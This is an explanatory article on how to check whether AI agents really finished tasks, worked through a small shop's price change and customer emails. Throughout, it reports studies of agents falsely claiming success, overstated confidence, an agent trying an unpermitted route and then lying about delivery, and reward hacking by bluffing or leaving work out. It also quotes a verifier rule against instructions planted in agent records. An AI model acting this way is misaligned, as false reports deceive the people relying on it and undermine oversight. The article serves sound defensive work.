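An easier alternative to checking the outcome directly is to have a second model read the run and judge whether it succeeded. Advani tested five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with several prompts. The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

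No judge exceeded 0.65 on tau2-bench, even with a checklist or the full specification of the correct outcome. The judges seem to have relied on the agent's tone. Depending on the judge, they gave failed runs with confident closing language completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher than failed runs in which the agent admitted the problem.

Simple text classifiers did better. They count words and pairs of words, give more weight to rarer ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones tend to appear in false successes. They reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that were not among the examples. On AppWorld, where they used the sequence of program calls and could pick out runs that mostly read data, they reached 0.95.

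Advani used the wording of the last message to label the false successes, which could make the tau2-bench result circular. But a classifier trained without that message scored almost as well as one trained on it alone (0.924 against 0.934, on an easier split of the data).

Two of the published comparisons make the judges look worse than they were. On AppWorld, their best AUROC was 0.54, but that test compared false successes with honest failures. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, and the right answer was no in both groups, so even a judge that was always right would have scored about 0.5.

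Advani also reports that a reviewer who examined the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. However, the published precision and recall imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a reviewer who examines 10% of runs can find at most about 22% of them, however good the judge is. The AUROC on tau2-bench doesn't depend on the share of runs that are false successes, so 0.83 against 0.64 is the fairer comparison.

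Half of the runs that the classifiers flagged at the 10% level were false alarms. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to 0.69 or less. For one type of classifier, 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new area raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. The shop would therefore need someone to check a good number of runs first.

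A newer judge with a narrower job did much better. FaithDetector, from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into separate claims and compare each with the agent's records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, the figures were 60% and 79%. One agent in the study reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" because a status check had passed, but the check's output showed an older version of the software. A reader can catch this by comparing the two version numbers, without access to the server.

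FaithDetector can't catch a record that is itself wrong. Park and Choi tested a judge that couldn't see the evidence it needed. They gave a stronger model the full text of the sign-up page, the latest changes and its own past verdicts, and told it to reject changes by default. It still accepted 9 changes, 4 of which had lowered sign-ups, and rejected 3 of 8 real improvements. On a second task, where the files themselves showed whether the agent had succeeded, the judge accepted no failures. The samples are tiny, but the contrast fits the rest of the evidence. Reading the transcript may be enough to check whether the shop's agent saved the right number, but not whether the 200 emails arrived.

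### How confident agents say they are

If a plain "done" means little, the shop could ask for the probability that the work is correct. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this for 100 difficult programming tasks. After one agent wrote a solution, a separate agent based on the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

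| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the early estimate was 45% because the agent did not know the exact name of a browser setting, but the reviewer gave 82% after seeing a neat piece of code that was wrong.

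Estimates made during the work could instead be too low. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. The estimate fell more in runs that succeeded (46 percentage points) than in those that failed (38). A harness that stopped the agent whenever its confidence dropped would have ended runs that were going to succeed.

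Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success among estimates of similar confidence. In one task, a standard reviewer gave an incomplete fix an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix 25%.

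For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount. Estimates can be well calibrated and still not help the shop choose what to check. If the agent said "35%" every time, it would be right on average, but the shop would not know which third of the work to accept.

These models are no longer the newest, and the gaps may differ on other benchmarks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 erred in the same direction on all five benchmarks tested, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66.

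Training can reduce the problem. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed, and rewarded it when that confidence matched the outcome. In a text-based game about household tasks, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. However, it mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could help the shop decide which jobs to give to a person, but not check whether today's price change worked.

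### When self-checking helps

Agents should still check their own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on command-line tasks. For each run, they found when the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and graded it, so they could compare the agent's later checks with the grade.

The agents checked their first solution in more than 99% of runs. When they reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But they caught only 61% of the wrong solutions, and when they reported no error, the solution was right just 52% of the time. They repaired about half of the errors they detected. The average success rate still rose by 25 percentage points from the first solution to the last.

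How much a clean check means depends on the difficulty of the task. In the experiments of Luo and colleagues, a correct solution passed the agent's checks about 90% of the time and a wrong one about 39%. If 90% of first attempts are right, as they might be for a simple price change, then after a clean check the chance of success is

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.39) ≈ 95%

If only 30% of first attempts are right, it is 50%.

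The error signals may be less reliable in some settings. An agent that reads a file on the command line normally sees its current contents, but a reloaded web page may be an old copy. The shop's agent should therefore rule out a cached page or a delay before it acts on a failed check.

### Errors that the agent carries forward

A wrong verdict does more harm when the agent relies on it later. Agents on long jobs keep notes or receive a summary of their earlier work, and a new session may have nothing else to go by. If a step is wrongly recorded as successful, the agent continues as if it had worked. The shop's agent might record that the page shows $45 when customers can't see that price, and then email 200 of them about it.

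Even a fairly low error rate compounds over many steps. Suppose a job has ten steps, and each note that a step succeeded is right 89% of the time, as in the airline tasks. If the errors are independent, there is a 31% chance (0.89¹⁰) that all ten notes are right.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that added four tasks to a list of six and reported that there were now 14. The wrong number also went into a file that recorded the project's state, where later sessions could have relied on it. The user happened to notice the jump, and the agent corrected the file. Across the study, dealing with a false claim that a user had challenged took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. These figures exclude false claims that no user noticed.

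If the notes wrongly list a step as failed, the agent is likely to repeat it. The same kind of mistake caused Claude Opus 4.5's duplicate blog reply and many of the duplicates in Mansoor and colleagues' simulations.

False failures hardly appear in the AppWorld and RUIBench results, but this is weak evidence that they are rare in practice. In those tests, the agent could normally see the result of a successful action, and no replies were lost on a network. An agent's report of failure is more trustworthy under those conditions than after a timeout.

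A note can reduce both risks if it records what the agent observed instead of a verdict. If the next session reads "emails sent", it may move on, and if it reads "emails failed", it may send them again. "Submitted 200 emails at 14:50, the service accepted all of them, delivery not checked" gives it a reason to check the service's records before doing either.

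## Building a check that stands outside the agent

The note "delivery not checked" helps only if someone then checks delivery. If the agent misread a page the first time, it may misread it again when the shop asks it to check. An outside check tests the success condition in a different way, without relying on the agent's account. A short program, a second model or a person with a phone can do this.

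*VReAct* (2026), a design for agents with built-in checks, requires every verdict to come from a component distinct from the one that did the work. But a separate component that reads the same wrong page as the agent will reach the same wrong verdict. Suppose that in a share c of failures, the cause also misleads the check, and that the check catches a share d of the rest. Its overall detection rate is then

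(1 − c) × d

If c is 30% and d is 95%, the check catches about 67% of failures. Raising d to 99% adds less than 3 percentage points, while halving c adds about 14. So it is often better to reduce what the agent and the check have in common before refining the check.

### What the agent and the check should not share

The check needs its own login. Suppose the shop keeps a test store beside the real one, and the owner gives the agent the test store's login by mistake. The agent changes the price there, reads it back and sees $45. A checking program with the same login also sees $45, but one with its own login to the real store finds that the price is still $40.

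The check should also run on a different network from the agent. If both run inside the shop's office, the private DNS may send them to an internal server that already has the new page, while customers still get the old one.

The check should not take its facts from the agent's summary. If the shop sells a mug in two sizes and the agent changes the price of the wrong one, it may report that product 118 now costs $45. A checker that takes the number 118 from the report will find $45 there and pass the run. The checker should get the product number from the shop's own list.

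A summary can also be persuasive without supporting evidence. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to see a reservation page it had never captured, then put two "confirmed" flights into a real calendar. In a case from *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), two model judges scored a plausible answer at 0.85 or higher, although the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on.

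A model that acts as the checker also needs protection from instructions in the agent's record, since a web page there might contain a sentence telling the reader to approve the run. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) therefore instructs its verifier to treat agent messages, tool results and web pages as untrusted evidence and not to follow any instructions in them.

Fixing the success condition before the run guards against a misread task. Suppose the agent reads $45 as $54, saves that price and records it as the target. A check that compares the page with the recorded target will pass. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that automatically extracted checks often compared results with values computed during the run, which tests consistency but not correctness. The researchers replaced those values with fixed targets.

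A check with read-only access cannot repair the failure it is meant to detect. If the agent saves the $45 price but does not publish it, a checker with editing rights might open the page, save it again and publish it by accident. It would then find $45 on the page and credit the agent. Read-only checks are also safe to repeat, which is why Mansoor and colleagues require them. Even so, grading can disturb a system. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) cites a study in which more frequent grading turned 17 of 142 published AppWorld successes into failures. The agent should not be able to edit the check or its results either.

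Finally, the check needs to run on its own timer. If it starts only when the agent reports completion, an agent that crashes after sending 100 emails will never trigger it.

The check also has to run before the evidence disappears. WorkArena, a set of test tasks in business software, uses a flag stored in the web page to detect changes to fields outside the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually clears the flag. When Abrich ran the check once after submission, the check passed all 36 runs in which an extra field had a new value. In a further test, a repaired copy that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 such runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

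An outside check won't catch the mistake if the owner typed $45 in the success condition but meant $54, because the agent and the check both use that condition. This is a reason to have a second person read the condition when the stakes are high.

### Who may declare a run finished

Most harnesses let the model decide when to stop. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 stop on a signal from the model. The signal can be a written marker such as "completed", a call to a finishing tool, or a reply without a tool call. In three other frameworks the harness decides, and the documentation for the remaining one was unclear on this point.

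The next experiment compared ways of ending a run on two-step tasks in scheduling and customer support. Eight models attempted 12 tasks six times each, for 576 runs per arm. Task completion was judged only by the state of the simulated system.

| What ends the run | Task completed | Run ended because the marker was missing | Run ended on a premature "completed" | Run stalled, waiting for a user with nothing to add |
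|---|---|---|---|---|
| A marker written by the agent | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| No further tool calls | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| The harness, with a plain reminder to continue | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| The harness, with a reminder that also allows default values | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

Agents succeeded 13 percentage points more often when the marker was not required (95% confidence interval 7 to 19). However, one small Qwen model accounts for 49 of the 75 extra successes, and 69 of its 72 runs with the marker required ended because it left the marker out. Another Qwen model did 25 points worse when the marker was not required. The agents that had to use the marker also had extra instructions about reporting, so the difference does not come from the stopping rule alone.

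A replay of 336 recorded runs changed only the rule for ending a run, which makes the rule's effect easier to isolate. The marker rule ended 114 runs correctly and cut off 70 too early. When the harness decided from the system's state instead, 164 runs ended correctly.

In the live runs, though, letting the harness decide worked no better than the marker until the reminder also allowed default values. That one change in wording doubled the success rate. The shop should be careful with this wording, because an agent told to fill gaps with defaults might guess a customer's missing address.

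Asking the agent whether it is sure does not replace a check. Wang and colleagues took models that had wrongly reported completion and asked them directly about the state of the task. All 820 answers repeated the error. In another experiment, they removed the tool for an unfinished step and told the models that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6% to 64%. Some models may have meant only that they had nothing left to do, and the same ambiguity is a risk whenever an agent hands work over to a scheduled program.

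The researchers' checks also had faults. They rebuilt the simulated system three times after finding defects in its back-off (the pauses between repeated attempts), in the check of a time field, and in the replacement for that check. In a separate test, their first rule for completion left out a required handover to a human, so it counted 20 tasks as complete from the first turn. A strict format check scored GPT-6 Astra at 0% at every stage because the model wrapped its replies in an extra layer of formatting. Without the wrapper, its reports were 100% correct in the middle of a task, but only 48% correct once the task was complete. A harness that waited for this model to report completion could keep a finished job running.

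For the shop, it helps to separate stopping from finishing. The agent may stop whenever it likes, but only the check can mark the run "finished":

1. The agent asks to stop, or reaches a limit on time or steps.
2. The harness runs the check.
3. If the verdict is "confirmed", the harness marks the run as finished.
4. If it is "absent", the harness returns the evidence to the agent, provided that another attempt is safe. Otherwise it alerts the owner.
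5. If it is "unknown", the harness marks the run as pending, with a time for the next check and a person responsible.

A run that hits its limit without a confirmed result should never have the same label as a finished one. Wang and colleagues found this problem in OpenHands, a framework for coding agents. OpenHands sets the status to "finished" when a reply has no tool call, even though it has a separate status for stuck agents.

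Some evidence suggests that such checks make final reports more accurate. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) tested three models with tools that sometimes wrongly reported success or failure. When the models could check the resulting state, incorrect final claims fell by 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs, though the benefit varied considerably between models. Wang introduced the faults deliberately, so the figure does not show how much a check would help in ordinary work.

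### When the check becomes a reward

Developers also use checks to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the check misses a failure, training therefore rewards it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that repeated rewards are enough for a model to learn to exploit such a gap in the check.

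*EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task whose reward did not depend on honesty. The task, built by OpenAI's Codex agent, was to deliver audio clips by an approved route. In two recorded runs, the model tried to deliver the clips without permission, and the tool rejected the attempt. The model apologised for the error in one run and falsely claimed to have delivered the clips in the other. In both runs, it later obtained permission, delivered the clips properly and earned the full reward. The check covered the choice of clips, the receipt and the final records, but not the conversation.

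This reward neither favours nor discourages the false claim. A reward based on how complete a report sounds could be worse. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may rate a report that admits partial coverage below one that claims full coverage, in which case training would penalise the admission. They offer this as a possible explanation for the overclaiming they measured, but did not test it.

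As *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* points out, an agent can report an unfinished task accurately and a successful one inaccurately. Developers can therefore score the report separately from the outcome. Suppose a success earns 1 and an honestly reported failure earns h. A false claim of success earns 1 if the check misses it and 0 if the check catches it. If the check catches a share d of false claims, such a claim earns 1 − d on average, so honesty pays better when

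h > 1 − d

With a detection rate of 86%, h has to be above 0.14. With a rate of 50%, it has to be above 0.5, so a success is worth less than twice as much as an admitted failure. A weaker check therefore requires a larger reward for honesty, which leaves the agent with less to gain from succeeding.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a similar trade-off on small models. They asked a model whether a Python function was correct. The model earned a reward of r for answering "buggy" if it also gave an input on which the function failed, and a reward of b for answering "correct", which was not checked. Let p be the share of the model's proposed inputs that expose the bug. On a buggy function, an honest attempt earns p × r on average, while bluffing by answering "correct" always earns b. The simplest prediction is that honesty survives training if the ratio p × r / b is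 above 1. In seven test conditions, which also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in widespread bluffing. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because p improved during training.

Too high a reward for finding bugs caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. An agent rewarded too much for admitting failure could likewise start to report failures that did not happen.

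An agent can also pass a check that only tests whether its report is true by claiming less. In *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), agents had to match a fixed set of orders with delivery records. In one kind of run, the agent left out required orders and reported truthfully on the rest. In an honest run, the agent got two quantities wrong but marked everything complete, so its report was less accurate than the selective one. The shop can catch such omissions by requiring a verdict for each of the 200 customers on a list that the agent cannot edit.

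Some graders credit a claimed success without checking the records. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* warns that such a grader rewards the report instead of the work, and that training on its scores may reinforce false reporting. It cites a model trained to simulate tool results that learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores but not its accuracy. Developers should therefore keep some checks out of training and use them only to test whether the others still work. A team that doesn't train models can make a similar mistake by rewriting its agent's instructions until one particular check passes.

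### Planting failures to test the check

Before the shop relies on a check, it should see whether the check catches failures it has planted on purpose. Software testers call this mutation testing. They start from a correct result, introduce one fault and run the check. In its test store, the shop could:

- leave the price at $40, or put $45 on the wrong product
- change a second product's price as well
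- save the new price without publishing it
- leave one customer off the mailing list, or include one twice
- write $54 in one of the emails
- place a bounce notice in the mailbox.

Abrich used this method to test the checks in two benchmarks, AppWorld and WorkArena. AppWorld's check rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work, but it passed six runs that repeated a correct action, such as a payment request, and left an extra record. Counting the new records fixed this without rejecting any correct runs. Testers also need to confirm that each planted fault makes the result wrong. Nine WorkArena runs skipped a field but still passed because the field's default value was already correct.

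A check that catches 20 of 20 planted failures could still have a true detection rate below 100%. A check with detection rate p would catch all 20 with probability p²⁰, which is 5% when p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86. The result therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least about 86%.

| Planted failures, all caught | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | at least 74% |
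| 20 | at least 86% |
| 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 | at least 99% |

If the check catches 19 of 20 failures, the figure falls to 78%. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent and resemble those that will occur in use. Twenty versions of the same fault are closer to one test than to twenty. In Abrich's audit, variants of the same task and fault received the same verdict in 107 of 109 groups.

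The planted faults are also invented. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) used invented faults because it had no collection of real failures to test against. The shop can start the same way, then add every real failure it finds.

The test should also include correct runs, because a check that rejects everything would catch all 20 failures. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) pairs each planted fault with a clean version and reports both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. It counts an abstention as an error in either case. The shop should likewise count "unknown" as an error when the test store clearly contains the answer. Otherwise, a check that always returns "unknown" would appear to make no errors.

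The test set can have gaps too. *VerifierBench* (2026) looks for them by altering the check and seeing whether the verdict on any test case changes. If the shop deletes the line that counts emails and every test result stays the same, none of the tests covers duplicates.

### False alarms, privacy and upkeep

Even a good check can produce many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 5% of price changes fail, and the check catches 95% of failures but also rejects 5% of successful changes. In 1,000 runs, it raises on average 47.5 correct alarms and 47.5 false ones. If the harness retried after every alarm, half of the retries would repeat a change that had already worked. An alarm should therefore lead to a second check, using a different method, before any retry.

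Checks often reject good work because they demand one form. Huang and colleagues describe a training task in which the agent had to clarify which booking was meant before cancelling it. The first check passed agents that guessed the right booking. The revised check required a question mark, so it could reject an agent that asked for clarification without one. The final version dropped that requirement. Abrich cites an audit of five computer-use benchmarks in which 15% of 150 sampled "fail" verdicts were wrong.

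Scale AI's *verifier design for cua*, a guide to checks for computer-using agents, compares programs with model graders. A program is cheap to run and no argument can change its verdict, but it checks only what its author wrote it to check. A model can judge layout or tone, but it is slower, costs more and can give different verdicts on the same run. The shop can use a program to check the price and the recipients, and a model or a person to judge whether the email is polite.

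Checks also handle private data, so the checker's account should have access only to the fields being tested. For each customer, the shop can store an identifier, a time and a verdict instead of the full message, and it should set a date for deleting the raw records.

A check can become outdated. When the shop raises the price again, a check for $45 will report a false failure. Each check needs an owner and an expiry date, and it should return "unknown" whenever it cannot read its source, for example when the bounce mailbox's password has expired. The shop can also plant a harmless failure every month, such as a false bounce notice, and confirm that the alert arrives. Wang and colleagues similarly ran their scoring program on blank and deliberately wrong answers to confirm that the scores fell sharply.

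### The shop's plan and the agent's report

The table shows the plan for the price change and the emails at 15:15, when the agent stops. The permitted recipients are the 200 customers, two test inboxes and the owner.

| Condition | Vantage point | Time of check | Verdict | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official record contains $45 | Content system, read-only account | 14:31 | Confirmed | Check the public page |
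| No other price has changed | Comparison with a price list saved before the run | 14:32 | Confirmed | None |
| A visitor sees $45 | Ordinary address, logged out, outside the shop's network | 14:31 | Unknown (the page shows $40, but a cached copy may last 300 seconds) | Look again after 14:35 |
| A visitor sees $45 | The same | 14:36 | Confirmed | Allow the emails to go out |
| The service has one message stating $45 for each permitted recipient and none for anyone else | Mailing service's records, read-only key | 15:10 | Confirmed | Watch for bounces |
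| The email arrives at the two main providers | Two test inboxes | 15:12 | Confirmed for one, unknown for the other | Look again at 16:00 |
| Each customer's email is delivered | Bounce mailbox, read by a scheduled program | 15:15 | Absent for 3, unknown for 197 | Phone the 3 customers, and look again tomorrow at 15:00 and after a week |
| Customers pay $45 | Order records | Not yet checked | Unknown | The owner looks at the first order and after a week |

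The run is therefore pending, although the agent has nothing more to do today. Its report could read:

> The price change is visible, but email delivery is unconfirmed. The content system accepted the new price at 14:30. At 14:36, a logged-out browser outside the shop's network showed $45 at the usual address, and no other price differs from the list saved before the run. I don't know whether the checkout charges $45. The mailing service had accepted all 200 customer emails by 15:10, and its records show one message per customer. At 15:12, the email was in one of the two test inboxes. Three emails have bounced, to customers 017, 092 and 164. I don't know whether the other 197 arrived or why the second test inbox is empty. A scheduled program will check that inbox at 16:00 and look for bounces tomorrow at 15:00. I recommend phoning the three customers and not resending the full list.

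The harness should fill in the times and verdicts from the check's records and let the agent write only the explanation, so that the agent cannot change an "unknown" to a "confirmed".

### How much checking a task deserves

An obvious objection is that all this costs more than changing a price. For many tasks, full checking would. A check is worth running if

f × d × L > k

where f is the chance that the action fails, d is the check's detection rate, L is the loss that catching the failure would prevent, and k is the cost of the check, including false alarms. Suppose 5% of price changes fail, the check catches 90% of failures, and an unnoticed failure would cost the shop $5 on each of 20 orders. The check then saves 0.05 × 0.9 × $100 = $4.50 on average. This easily justifies one page load but not an hour of the owner's time.

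Whether a mistake can be undone affects when to check as well as how much. If the shop can undo it, a check after the agent acts can prevent most of the loss. Otherwise, a later check can only reveal the damage, so most of the checking effort has to come before the action.

| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm** | Spot-check some runs, such as a change to a product description | Test one example first, such as a courtesy email |
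| **Serious harm** | Check every run soon afterwards, such as a price change on a best-selling product | Have a person approve the action, and check before and after, such as deleting customer records or making a large payment |

Spot checks can be slow to find a fault. If the shop checks a random tenth of its routine runs, a fault that affects every run will reach an average of ten runs by the time one is checked. That delay may be acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for overcharging.

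The setup time per check also falls the more often the check is used. Setting up a read-only account and a test inbox may take an afternoon, which is far too long for one price change but reasonable for a shop that makes fifty a year.

The owner should choose the level of checking when writing the success condition. If the agent chose the level during the run, the same misjudgement that caused a mistake could also lead the agent to treat the task as too minor to check.
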